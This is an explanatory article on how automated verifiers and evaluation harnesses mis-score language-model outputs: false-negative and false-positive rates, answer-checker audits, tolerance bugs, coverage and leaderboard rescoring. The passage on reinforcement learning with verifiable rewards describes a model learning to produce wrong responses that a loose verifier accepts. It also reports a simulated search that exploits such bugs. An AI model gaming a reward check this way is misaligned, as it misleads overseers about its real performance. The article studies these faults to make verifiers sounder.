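# How reliable automated verifiers are, and how AI evaluation scores are calibrated

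## How an automatic score is produced and where it can go wrong

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for AI systems with a rule for marking the results. Companies publish benchmark scores when they release a model, researchers use them to compare methods, and government institutes use them to gauge what the newest systems can do. For most benchmarks, nobody marks the answers by hand. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) defines an automated evaluation as one with scoring "without direct human judgement of correctness for individual test items". The guide was published by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union.

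A verifier is the program or model that decides whether an output is correct. It is part of an evaluation harness, the software that sends tasks to a model, collects the outputs, runs the verifier and computes the score. Both can have faults, so a published score can reflect their mistakes as well as the model's. Score calibration means establishing what a score corresponds to. Evaluators check the score against labels they trust, the benchmark authors' own scoring code, or the results of people and trivial programs on the same tasks.

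### From a task to a reported score

A benchmark might contain an arithmetic word problem about a shop's takings, stored with the reference answer 1200. The harness inserts the problem into a prompt template, which includes an instruction to finish with a line that begins "Answer:". Implementations differ even at this step. The research group Epoch AI, in *Why benchmarking is hard*, compared four public implementations of GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions, and no two used the same prompt and settings.

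Next, before the verifier runs, the harness sends the prompt to the model, often through a commercial provider. Epoch AI ran the same open models through different providers and got different scores, partly because some providers returned empty responses, truncated responses or error messages. If the model has to act as an agent, running commands or editing files, software called a scaffold gives it tools. Changing only the scaffold moved GPT-5's score on one coding benchmark by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%.

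Suppose the model reasons for a page and ends with "Answer: £1,200.00". The harness has to find the answer in that text, a step called extraction. Harnesses commonly do this with a regular expression, a pattern that describes the form of the string to look for. A pattern built around "Answer:" would work here, but it would find nothing if the model had written "The shop took £1,200.00". Inspect, the evaluation harness of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), marks such an output incorrect, according to UK AISI's *Scoring Policy*.

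A model can lose many points when the scoring program fails to extract its answers. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) scored 36 models on 15 tasks with regular expressions and matching rules, then compared the verdicts with those of a language model that agreed with human annotators on 97.5% of a sample. They asked every model to end with "Final answer:". On mathematics problems, more than 60% of Llama-3 70B's outputs did not fit the pattern, and failed extraction alone lowered its accuracy score by 29 points.

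The next step is normalisation, which removes differences that should not matter. According to UK AISI's *Standard Scorers*, Inspect's numeric matching strips currency symbols and thousands separators, which turns the shop's takings into 1200.00. The verifier then compares the result with the reference answer. Because 1200.00 and 1200 are equal as numbers but not as strings of characters, a verifier that compares strings would reject a correct answer. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, reports that a model named Primus-Merged scored 0.3% under exact matching and 80.0% when only the beginning had to match. Neither score is necessarily the model's true accuracy, since a lenient rule may also accept wrong answers.

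The comparison yields a verdict, normally 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect. Sometimes the verifier gives no verdict because it crashed, ran out of time or returned something unreadable. *VerifierBench* (2026), a benchmark for verifiers themselves, distinguishes these cases from valid passes and fails. The share of outputs that get a verdict is the verifier's coverage, and the harness needs a rule for scoring the rest. If a verifier accepts 540 of 1,000 outputs, rejects 360 and crashes on 100, the score is 54% when crashes count as failures and 60% when the harness excludes them. The coverage figure misses some crashes, because a verifier that catches its own internal error and returns "fail" still counts as having reached a verdict.

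Finally the harness averages the verdicts, over repeated attempts if there were several and then over tasks. The average is the reported score.

### Three families of verifier

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of verifiers, mostly ones whose verdicts serve as rewards in training. It groups verifiers by what they compare an output with. Answer checkers extract a final answer and test whether it is equivalent to the reference answer. GPQA-Diamond is usually scored this way, by extracting a letter from A to D and comparing it with the stored one.

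Execution-based verifiers check a model's output by running it. In SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problem reports from Python projects, the harness runs the project's tests on the model's code. The code passes if it makes the failing tests pass without breaking others. Proof checking is also in this category, as when a model writes a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

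Judges are language models that read an output and decide whether it is correct. SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, uses one because a correct name or date can be written in many ways. According to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, verifiers written as code are fast, cheap and reproducible, but they can reject a valid answer written in an unexpected form. The same article notes that judges can handle free text, but their verdicts can vary from run to run and need to be calibrated against those of human graders.

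Different types of verifier also tend to make different mistakes. In the studies that Gupta and Joshi collected, rule-based answer checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers and test suites by accepting faulty programs, while judges tend to err towards accepting, with some exceptions. A Lean check shows only that the proof establishes the formal statement, which may not express the intended problem. The fault can also lie outside the checking program, in a wrong or incomplete reference answer, in the extraction rules and configuration, or in access that lets a model alter the verifier.

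### What verifier errors do to a score

A false negative is a correct output that the verifier rejects, and the false-negative rate (FNR) is the share of correct outputs it rejects. A false positive is an incorrect output that the verifier accepts, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of incorrect outputs it accepts. Because only incorrect outputs can become false positives, an FPR of 2% adds less than two points to a score unless every output is incorrect.

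Let a model be right on 60% of 1,000 tasks, and let the verifier have an FNR of 10% and an FPR of 2%. Of the 600 correct outputs it accepts 540. Of the 400 incorrect ones it accepts 8. That makes 548 passes, and the harness reports 54.8%. With p for the true accuracy, the same count reads:

observed score = p(1 − FNR) + (1 − p)FPR

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives the share of outputs that pass from the law of total probability. An output passes either because it is correct and the judge accepts it, or because it is incorrect and the judge accepts it by mistake. Epidemiologists use the same relation for screening tests, where the share of people who test positive differs from the share who are ill.

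If p is a model's true accuracy, its expected score is FPR + p(1 − FNR − FPR), where FPR is the share of incorrect answers the verifier accepts and FNR is the share of correct answers it rejects. A model with no correct answers therefore scores the FPR, and a perfect model scores 1 − FNR. These errors also shrink the differences between models, so with an FNR of 10% and an FPR of 2%, two models whose true accuracies are five points apart get scores 4.4 points apart. The errors cancel when p equals FPR/(FPR + FNR), which is about 17% in this example. Scores are too high for models below that accuracy and too low for models above it. For a judge that accepts 30% of incorrect answers and rejects 10% of correct ones, an example from Lee and colleagues, the errors cancel at 75%.

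Gupta and Joshi tested two verifiers on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. A rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no incorrect ones, while a judge rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of incorrect ones. Under the formula, a model with a true accuracy of 60% would score 53.8% with the checker and 63.7% with the judge. Anyone who knows both error rates can solve the formula for the true accuracy, p, provided the rates still hold for the outputs being scored.

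### How a ranking can reverse

A verifier with the same error rates for every model shrinks the gaps between their scores but keeps their order, as long as FNR and FPR add up to less than 100%. If the error rates differ between models, the order can change. Suppose the FPR is 2% for two models. Model A has a true accuracy of 70%, but the way it formats answers raises its FNR to 15%, so it scores 0.70 × 0.85 + 0.30 × 0.02 = 60.1%. Model B has a true accuracy of 65% and an FNR of 3%, so it scores 0.65 × 0.97 + 0.35 × 0.02 = 63.75%. Model B scores almost four points higher even though its true accuracy is five points lower.

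Real models show the same pattern. In the comparison by Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, rule-based scoring lowered Qwen-3 32B's accuracy on multiple-choice tasks by 24 points and dropped it about 18 places among the 36 models. Gemma-3 4B lost no accuracy and rose six places. Nearly all of Qwen's loss occurred because the harness extracted an answer but then failed to match it with the reference.

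Judges can also reverse the order of two models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate, but one judge put it 12.7 points behind and another put it 11.5 points behind. Both 95% confidence intervals excluded zero, so anyone relying on the usual statistical check would have accepted the wrong order. Both judges were much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma than for Qwen. The judges did better on mathematics questions, but they still put Gemma about four points behind when the models were nearly tied.

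### Sampling error and verifier error

A benchmark's questions are a sample of those that could have been included, and a different sample would give a somewhat different score because of random sampling error. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard error of a pass-or-fail score as √(s(1 − s)/n), where s is the observed score and n is the number of tasks. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the score. For a score of 77% on GPQA-Diamond's 198 questions, that is about six percentage points each way. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and settings for one model, the average scores were between 74% and 80%, and the differences were not statistically significant.

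More tasks shrink this error. They do nothing about a verifier that is wrong at a steady rate. For the model above, with a true accuracy of 60% and an expected score of 54.8%, Miller's formula gives these intervals around that score:

| Tasks | 95% interval | Includes the true 60%? |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 45.0% to 64.6% | Yes |
| 1,000 | 51.7% to 57.9% | No |
| 10,000 | 53.8% to 55.8% | No |

Enlarging a benchmark makes its score more precise but does not remove the bias caused by verifier errors, even if those errors are random. A verifier that randomly rejects one in ten correct answers will reject about a tenth of them on a benchmark of any size, and at this accuracy there are far too few false positives to offset the loss.

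The simple formula for sampling error assumes that questions are independent, but benchmarks often ask several about the same passage of text. Miller found that allowing for this tripled the standard error on one reading-comprehension test. Repeated attempts at each question average out the variation in the model's answers, but not the error that comes from which questions the benchmark happens to include. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separates benchmark accuracy, which is performance on these particular questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Estimates of generalized accuracy need wider intervals because they must also account for the choice of questions, and a biased verifier distorts estimates of both.

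Scores from judges have another source of error, which is a particular judge's tendency to favour a particular system. Only adding judges averages this out, however many tasks are used. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) isolated this tendency in an analysis of 350,000 judgments. With one judge and unlimited tasks, two systems would still need to differ by 0.40 to 1.09 points on a scale from 0 to 5, depending on the benchmark, for the difference to be detectable. Those figures come from a panel that included a deliberately weak judge, and current judges alone did better. This error almost disappeared when judges compared two answers side by side, but a system then won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first.

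### Reference points for checking a score

To measure a verifier's error rates, people have to mark a sample of outputs by hand and compare their marks with the verifier's. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks for this wherever scoring is automatic. A reference solution can reveal some faults with less work. It is a worked solution, such as a code patch, that should pass if the task and the verifier are sound, and Anthropic recommends one for each task. If it fails, the evaluator knows that something is broken before running any model. If it passes, the verifier might still reject a different correct solution or accept a wrong one.

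A floor score is the score a trivial system gets, such as one that guesses or does nothing. Guessing averages 25% when each question has four options. On tasks that require action, an agent that does nothing should score zero, so any points it gets are false positives.

A baseline is the score or human completion time that readers compare a result with. Without one, it is hard to tell whether a score of 10% is strong or poor. A baseline is miscalibrated when it doesn't match its label, for instance when an "expert" score comes from people outside the field.

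A reference implementation is the scoring code or setup that evaluators treat as authoritative, usually the benchmark authors' own. Evaluators often write their own version, as Epoch AI notes for GPQA-Diamond. Running both versions on the same outputs shows whether they score differently. Even if they agree, the answer key may contain errors, which both versions would repeat.

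## Mathematical answer checkers that reject a trailing full stop

Measuring a verifier's error rates usually requires people to mark outputs by hand, but false negatives in mathematical answer checkers can be found without this. The tester rewrites a reference answer without changing its value, then has the checker compare the two versions. Any rejection is a false negative because the versions are equivalent. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Esther Xin, September 2026) tested four configurations of common answer checkers this way. They accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewritten answers, and many of the rejections came from stray whitespace or punctuation, such as a full stop after the answer.

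The technique is a form of metamorphic testing, which T. Y. Chen, S. C. Cheung and S. M. Yiu proposed in a 1998 report that is now online as *Metamorphic Testing* (2020). Software testers often have no correct answers to check a program against. A tester may not know the sine of 1.234 to a hundred digits, but it must equal the sine of π − 1.234, so a program that returns two different values has a bug. Researchers who apply the idea to language models usually reword the question and check whether the model's answer changes. Xin instead reworded the answers to test the verifier.

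Xin calls a rewrite certified-equivalent if it preserves meaning by construction. If a verifier compares a reference answer with such a rewrite and rejects it, the rejection is a proven false negative. If a rewrite instead changes the meaning, for instance by adding one to a whole number, any acceptance is a proven false positive. The proof covers only mathematical value. Xin counts 12/36 as equivalent to 1/3, which is right as arithmetic but would be wrong for a problem that asks for lowest terms.

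### The answers, the verifiers and the contract matrix

Xin started from 4,990 reference answers. Existing collections of mathematics problems, including GSM8K (school-level word problems) and MATH (competition problems), supplied 2,990 of them. Xin generated the other 2,000 because sets and intervals made up only 0.1% of the existing answers, too few to test. The audit applied 43 transformations, in 14 groups, and ran four verifier configurations on the results, which produced 307,420 verdicts without running a language model.

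Two of the four verifiers are settings of *Math-Verify*, a Hugging Face library that extracts an answer from text, converts it to a symbolic expression using the Python library SymPy, and compares it with the reference. One setting looks for LaTeX, the code used to typeset formulas, and the other for plain expressions such as 1/2. The third verifier is a string normaliser from the DeepSeek-Math project, which cleans up two strings and checks whether they match. The fourth is a cascade that tries an exact string match, then a numerical comparison with some tolerance, then symbolic algebra.

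These programs do different jobs, so a string normaliser that was not designed to extract answers is not at fault for rejecting an answer inside a LaTeX box. Xin therefore drew up a contract matrix, a table of which groups of rewrites each verifier is meant to handle, and a rejection counts as an error only if the table lists that group of rewrites for that verifier.

Whether a verifier should accept some input forms depends on its contract, and Xin reports those forms separately. For answers in a LaTeX box, Math-Verify accepted 75.1% in its LaTeX setting and 8.0% in its plain-expression setting, while the string normaliser accepted none. Xin doesn't count these rejections as defects, but a harness that sent boxed answers straight to the normaliser would mark all of them wrong.

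### How much the four configurations accepted

The table gives Xin's results for rewrites that preserve meaning. The fifth column adds back the pairs outside each verifier's contract, using the rejection rates Xin published for those pairs.

| Configuration | Pairs in contract | Accepted | Coverage | Accepted, all 31,266 pairs | Accepted, without synthetic answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| String normaliser | 28,570 | 95.2% | 100% | 87.0% | 87.8% |
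| Cascade | 31,266 | 87.3% | 87.3% | 87.3% | 88.3% |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX | 31,266 | 79.9% | 100% | 79.9% | 84.1% |
| Math-Verify, plain | 22,953 | 53.8% | 100% | 41.7% | 57.5% |

The 53.8% and 95.2% figures rest on different sets of pairs, although Xin describes the range between them as a spread on identical inputs. Under the contract, the string normaliser is not scored on sets and unreduced fractions, all 2,696 of which it rejected. Including them lowers its score to the cascade's level. The plain-expression setting is not scored on 8,313 pairs, and including those lowers its score to 41.7%. Xin calls the contract assignments a judgement and published the matrix so that others could contest it. The assignments are a fair way to look for bugs, but someone choosing a verifier for a benchmark may care more about the fifth column, since models can write answers in any form.

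The synthetic answers matter less. Removing them narrows the gap between the best and worst configurations from 41 points to 31. Xin writes that the ranking stays the same, but the cascade moves half a point ahead of the normaliser.

The two Math-Verify settings gave different verdicts on 49.9% of the pairs, partly because 8,313 of the pairs are in forms that the plain-expression setting isn't meant to read. Judging by the rejection rates for each form, those pairs account for between 7,200 and 7,500 of the roughly 15,600 disagreements. On the forms that both settings are meant to read, they still disagree about 36% of the time. Readers therefore can't tell which verifier a paper used if it reports only "scored with Math-Verify".

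*Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026) reports a small manual check from January 2026 in which Math-Verify rejected `\dfrac{1}{4}` when the reference was `\frac{1}{4}`, the same fraction in larger type. In Xin's audit, the plain-expression setting rejected the same kind of rewrite and the LaTeX setting accepted it, so the rejection may come from the setting used rather than from the library as a whole.

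It is also unclear how many people use either setting alone. Xin describes LaTeX extraction as the library's default, but Hugging Face says the default combines both kinds of extraction and recommends that combination for reading model outputs. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), which compared five mathematics verifiers by hand, notes that some details of Math-Verify changed between versions. Gupta and Joshi, like Xin, recommend that papers state the verifier's version, extraction settings and coverage along with its name.

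### Full stops and line breaks

Xin started from a Hugging Face report that one evaluation harness accepted only about 94% of its own reference answers. Hugging Face blamed LaTeX parsing for the rest. Xin found that simpler problems, whitespace and punctuation, caused 93.0% of the failures inside the contract for Math-Verify's LaTeX setting and 74.1% for its plain-expression setting. Both settings accepted `\frac{1}{2}` but rejected the same string with a full stop or a line break after it.

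Xin concludes that most of the remaining error is easy to fix. The string normaliser's results support this, because it rejected only 4.4% of the whitespace and punctuation rewrites, while the LaTeX setting rejected 37.2%.

The 93.0% is weaker evidence than it looks, because whitespace and punctuation rewrites made up 15,704 of the 31,266 pairs and so had far more chances to cause failures than anything else. Sets supplied only 634 pairs, and the LaTeX setting rejected 37.5% of those, slightly more than its rate for whitespace. If the audit had contained as many sets as stray full stops, the two would have caused about the same number of failures. The rejection rate for each form does not depend on this mix, so it is the better figure to take from the audit.

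Even the rejection rates depend on which edits Xin included. The plain-expression setting rejected exactly half of the whitespace and punctuation pairs (7,852 of 15,704), which suggests that it always rejects some edits and always accepts others. If so, a different choice of edits would have given a different rate, and the 95% interval of 49.2% to 50.8% does not account for that.

The rejections are surprising because Math-Verify's documentation says that its parser cleans up dots and spaces. The documentation also says that the program extracts nothing from LaTeX unless it is inside delimiters such as dollar signs, and Xin's paper does not describe how the audit wrapped the answers. CAMEL-AI's *Source code for camel.verifiers.math_verifier*, which calls Math-Verify, has an option to add LaTeX delimiters to both answers before parsing. A full stop inside the delimiters may have a different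 effect from one outside them, so another harness could produce a different rejection rate.

Judges seem to have little trouble with trailing punctuation. *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026) tested its answer grader on 473 constructed cases. The grader accepted all 30 competition answers with trailing punctuation and rejected all 36 whole numbers that were off by one. It made three errors, each time accepting an empty answer, which a simple rule would have prevented.

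### Coverage, and why a crash is not a rejection

Unlike the others, the cascade failed only by stopping with a parsing error. It reached a verdict on 27,299 of the 31,266 pairs and accepted the rewritten answer in all of them. It never reached a verdict on a set or an unreduced fraction.

Xin measured coverage, the share of inputs that get a verdict, by running each comparison in a separate process with a five-second limit and recording crashes and timeouts separately from rejections. Timeouts happen in practice. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* notes that one of its five verifiers, from the PRIME project, sometimes stalled.

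Separating crashes from rejections matters most for false positives. If a verifier crashes on all 100 wrong answers it receives and each crash counts as a rejection, its false-positive rate is 0%, the same as a perfect verifier's, although it has not judged any of the answers. Xin enters "n/a" in such cases.

In *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (June 2026), Jaideep Ray gave 80 faulty tool calls to jsonschema, a program that checks whether structured data has the required form. The program could not parse any of them, so it accepted none. Its coverage was therefore zero, and this apparently perfect result showed nothing about its ability to spot a bad call.

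A crash and a wrong rejection may have the same effect on a model's benchmark score, since a correct answer loses its point either way if the harness gives zero for a crash. Xin writes that the cascade and the string normaliser fail for opposite reasons, but the audit's counts imply that the normaliser rejected nearly every pair on which the cascade crashed, so a model would lose points on almost the same answers with either. The practical advantage of a crash is that the harness can detect it and send the answer to a second verifier, whereas it cannot identify which rejections are wrong.

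Xin recorded 100% coverage for both Math-Verify settings because the library always returned true or false. Ray counted parse errors separately and got 90% coverage for the same library. The two figures are not directly comparable because the inputs differed, but reports that give a coverage figure need to define coverage.

### When a wrong number is close enough

The audit's tests with changed meanings exposed one clear fault, which was in the cascade's numerical step. That step accepts an answer if it differs from the reference by no more than one part in 10,000, a relative tolerance of 10⁻⁴. Dividing the difference by the reference shows the consequence:

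| Reference | Answer | Relative difference | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,001 | 0.001 | Rejected |
| 10,000 | 10,001 | 0.0001 | Accepted |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,100 | 0.0001 | Accepted |

The permitted error grows with the size of the reference answer. It is 0.1 for an answer of 1,000, 1 for 10,000 and 100 for a million. In general, a verifier with relative tolerance r accepts an integer that is off by one once the reference answer reaches about 1/r.

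Xin observed this. The cascade rejected every off-by-one answer when the reference was below 10,000 and accepted all 206 when it was 10,000 or more. The other three configurations rejected every off-by-one answer. The cascade's false-positive rate over all 1,287 cases was 16.0%, but that figure depends entirely on how many large references the test contained. The fault would never appear on the American competition AIME, where every answer is a whole number below 1,000, but it would affect every off-by-one answer on a benchmark whose answers are counts of 10,000 or more.

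The exact threshold depends on how relative error is defined. The standard closeness function added to Python in *Issue #19543* divides the difference by the larger of the two values. With a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, it accepts 10,000 for a reference of 9,999, but a rule that divides by the reference rejects it. The size of the tolerance matters more. The checker described in HKUST NLP's *(Math) Evalution* has a default relative tolerance of 10⁻⁹, which raises the point at which it accepts an answer that is off by one from ten thousand to a billion.

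Verifiers still need some tolerance, because they should be able to accept 0.333333 for 1/3, and strict graders can reject answers over rounding, as happened on the agent benchmark CORE-Bench. The tolerance should depend on the quantity, with none for a count of people in a room and some for a measurement that has passed through several steps of arithmetic.

Benchmark designers have handled this in several ways. *SpatialBench* (2025), a set of biology data-analysis tasks, can use an absolute tolerance, a fixed number of units in either direction. One task has a reference answer of 1,374,915 cells and accepts answers within 50, whereas the cascade's relative tolerance would have allowed an error of 137. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) writes the accepted range into each reference answer, with a margin of about 5% for quantities such as national budgets. *OfficeQA Pro* (2026), whose answers are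 almost all numbers, uses zero tolerance by default but also reports accuracy at looser thresholds, so readers can see whether a model's wrong answers were near misses.

*MedPhysBench* (2026) measured how much tolerance its medical physics questions needed. For each type of question, the researchers randomly changed the decimal inputs of 300 items by up to 0.05% and recorded how far the answers moved. They then chose the smallest tolerance, from a short list between 0.2% and 5%, that covered nearly all of these shifts plus the rounding of the final answer. For most types it was 1%.

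The paper also tested which mistakes the tolerance band would let through, by calculating the answers that 97 known mistakes would produce and counting how many the grader caught. The grader caught a mistake when the resulting error was large compared with the band. It never caught the omission of either of two correction factors in one kind of radiation-beam calibration, even though leaving them out breaks the protocol. Those omissions changed the answer so little that any band narrow enough to catch them would also have rejected some answers that differed only by rounding.

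### Fuzzing loose and strict verifiers

Xin's wrong answers were short and differed from the reference in a controlled way. Ray looked for false positives in whole responses using fuzzing, in which a program generates many awkward inputs to expose faults in another program. Ray's fuzzer produced responses with known labels, such as one that mentions the right number and then gives a different final answer. Ray ran each response through a loose verifier and a strict one, and flagged a possible bug when only the loose one accepted it.

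The loose verifiers were deliberately faulty. The one for mathematics looked for a number anywhere in the response. Over ten runs of 120 wrong responses each, it accepted an average of 83.2%, while the strict verifier accepted none. Loose verifiers for tool calls and short programs accepted 86.9% and 55.7% of wrong outputs, and their strict counterparts accepted none. The same person designed the test cases and the strict verifiers, which makes the zeros less impressive. Ray claims these results only for the generated cases and does not treat the strict verifier as proof of correctness.

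In an experiment that added the mathematical checks one at a time, the loosest verifier accepted 100 of the 120 wrong responses. Requiring a phrase or box that marked the final answer cut this to 28. Checking for contradictory final answers didn't lower the count further, but reading numbers more strictly lowered it to zero.

Ray also ran 100 mathematical cases through existing software. Math-Verify accepted all 40 correct responses and 10 of the 60 that Ray had labelled wrong. All ten contained the right value in the prose but had no marked final answer. Whether accepting them was an error depends on whether a marker is required. Ray required one, but Hugging Face built Math-Verify to find answers in any format, because earlier checkers had marked models' answers wrong for their phrasing. A verifier built on SymPy that required a marked final answer accepted all 40 correct responses and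 none of the other 60. However, it could parse only 76 of the 100 responses, compared with 90 for Math-Verify, so it might reject more correct answers from a real model.

False positives are especially harmful in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where the verifier's output is the reward, so the model learns to produce whatever the verifier accepts. Ray imitated this with programs that searched among fixed response templates and kept those that earned the most reward. With the loose mathematics verifier, one search reached an average reward of 0.967 out of 1, while the strict verifier accepted only 15.4% of the same responses. In all 100 trials, it took at most four tries to find a wrong response that the loose verifier would accept. No language model was trained, so these results show how easy the bugs were to find, not how often a real model would learn to exploit them.

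### From rewritten answers to real outputs

Neither study measures how often a verifier errs on the answers that models actually write. For that, the rejection rate for each form has to be weighted by how common the form is:

false-negative rate = sum over forms of (share of correct outputs in that form × rejection rate for that form)

Suppose 2% of a model's correct answers carry stray whitespace or punctuation and 4% are sets. At the rejection rates Xin's audit found for the LaTeX setting, the model would lose 0.02 × 37.2% + 0.04 × 37.5%, or about 2.2% of its correct answers. Sets account for two thirds of that loss. A model that ends every answer with a full stop could lose many times more.

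Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested rule-based checkers on real model answers to mathematics problems. They used GPT-4o to label 8,000 responses and confirmed on 1,000 of them that its labels agreed closely with people's. More than 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were correct. But the checkers rejected 14% of correct answers on average, and up to 22% on a harder dataset. These rejections became more common as the models grew stronger. The results on real answers confirm the general direction of Xin's findings, that checkers produce many false negatives and few false positives.

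They do not confirm the size of the false-negative rate. Xin's audit could overstate the rate for real outputs as easily as understate it, because half of its rewrites add whitespace or punctuation, although Xin suggests that it gives a lower bound. The two Math-Verify settings rejected 20.1% and 46.2% of the rewrites, both more than the 14% average that Huang and colleagues found.

The main causes may differ too. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) examined 226,000 responses that the PRIME verifier had rejected. Two language models both marked the same 38.5% as correct. That figure is a share of rejections, not a false-negative rate. The most common cause of these apparent errors was ordinary language in the response or the reference. Formatting, including missing spaces, came next, followed by differences in notation, such as an interval written as an inequality. Xin's audit treats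 text around an answer as a matter of contract and does not count it as an error, so it could not have found the most common cause in *TinyV*.

The clearest evidence of the effect on published scores comes from the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's ranking of openly available models. Its mathematics test had 1,324 problems, and each model was supposed to end its answer with the sentence "Final answer is [ANSWER]. I hope it is correct." Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) describes how the company replaced the old checker with Math-Verify in February 2025 and rescored all 3,751 models. The average score rose by 4.66 points, or 61 more problems marked correct per model. Scores for Qwen models more than doubled. Scores for DeepSeek models almost tripled, largely because these models put their answers in LaTeX boxes that the old checker could not read. Some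 models climbed 200 places or more in the overall ranking.

Hugging Face gave individual examples of the old checker's mistakes but published no false-positive rate for the new one, so part of the gain could come from the new checker accepting wrong answers. The examples make it unlikely that this explains most of the gain. For instance, one model ended its solution with "Concluding he has \boxed{5} cars", and the old checker found no answer.

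## MMLU and DROP on the Open LLM Leaderboard

Two years before Hugging Face replaced the Open LLM Leaderboard's mathematics checker, users noticed strange scores on two of its other benchmarks, MMLU and DROP. MMLU is a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, and DROP is a test of reading and arithmetic. The leaderboard ran both through an evaluation harness from EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research lab.

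### Three MMLU scores for one model

In 2023, users noticed that LLaMA-65B, then the leaderboard's top model, had a much lower MMLU score there than in the LLaMA paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traced the gap to differences in scoring code. The LLaMA team had adapted the original code, written by the Berkeley researchers who created MMLU, while the leaderboard used EleutherAI's version. Hugging Face tested eight models with both implementations and a third from HELM, Stanford's collection of benchmarks.

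All three programs gave the model five solved examples and then a question ending in "Answer:". The prompts differed slightly. For example, EleutherAI's left out the line naming the subject and put "Choices:" before the options. The programs differed more in what they compared. A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, and a program can use those probabilities in several ways.

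One MMLU question asks how the 2008 financial crisis affected America's international reputation. The correct answer is A, "It damaged support for the US model of political economy and capitalism".

- The original code compares the probabilities of the four letters A, B, C and D, and ignores every other token.
- HELM takes the most probable token of all as the model's answer, which has to be "A".
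- EleutherAI's harness, as it stood in January 2023, compares the probabilities of the four whole answers, each made up of the letter and the text after it.

Suppose a model gives "The" a probability of 30%, "A" 20% and "B" 15%, with C and D lower still. The original code marks it correct because A is more likely than the other letters. HELM marks it wrong because the model would have written "The". EleutherAI's result depends on the rest of each answer, because its harness adds up the logarithms of the token probabilities, and every extra token lowers the sum. If each word is one token, option A's text has 12 tokens and option D's, "It reduced global use of the US dollar", has eight. With an average probability of 0.5 per token for A and 0.4 for D, the sums are −8.3 and −7.3, so the harness picks D. Dividing each sum by the number of tokens, an optional step, would make it pick A.

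Hugging Face published these scores, given here as percentages:

| Model | Original code | HELM | EleutherAI harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| LLaMA-13B | 47.0 | 47.1 | 37.7 |
| LLaMA-7B | 35.1 | 33.9 | 34.2 |
| RedPajama-INCITE-7B | 26.9 | 27.5 | 34.0 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |
| Falcon-7B | 25.4 | 27.8 | 35.0 |

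On MMLU, LLaMA-65B scored 14.8 points lower with EleutherAI's harness than with the original code, while Falcon-40B scored only 3.1 points lower and so rose from third place to first. Falcon-7B rose from last to fifth. For every model, scores from the original code and HELM differed by at most 2.4 points.

The three weakest models scored near 25%, the rate expected from guessing, when the harness compared answer letters, but 33% to 35% when it compared whole answers. Possibly, a weak model can assign a higher probability to the right answer's text without being able to connect that text to its letter. The table can't confirm this because EleutherAI's prompt was also different.

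Hugging Face considered choosing the implementation with the highest average score and wrote that this would favour the original code, although HELM was slightly ahead in Hugging Face's own table, at 42.6% against 42.3%. Volunteers changed EleutherAI's harness to match the original code, and Hugging Face began rescoring the leaderboard. The new scores could be compared with those in the LLaMA paper, but nobody had shown that comparing letters measured knowledge better.

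The same problem still occurs. *SafetyRepro* (2026) ran Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct through EleutherAI's harness, HELM and Inspect with the same nominal settings, on three benchmarks that include TruthfulQA. Each framework scored a different kind of answer, so the paper does not treat the results as a simple comparison of frameworks.

### How DROP's scoring mishandled numbers

DROP tests whether a model can count, sort or calculate using information from a passage. Hugging Face added DROP to the leaderboard later in 2023 and published an investigation three weeks later. According to Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard*, most models had scored below 10 out of 100 on DROP, including many that did well on the other benchmarks.

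DROP's main score, F1, measures how many words an output shares with the reference answer. Precision is the share of the output's words that are in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's words that are in the output. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so extra words lower the score even when the answer is right.

Before counting words, the scoring code normalised both texts. In one of Hugging Face's examples the reference answer was 10. The model wrote 10, left a blank line and went on: "Passage: The 2011 census recorded a population of 1,001,360". The code handled this in four steps:

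1. It split the text at spaces, hyphens and vertical bars. Line breaks were not on the list, so the 10, the blank line and "Passage:" stayed together as one piece.
2. It removed punctuation, which took away the colon.
3. It rewrote every piece that it could read as a number in a standard form. The reference became 10.0, but the output's first piece still contained "Passage" and did not count as a number.
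4. It removed articles and the remaining whitespace, which finally separated 10 from "passage".

The output now contained "10" and the reference "10.0". They had no word in common, so a correct answer scored zero.

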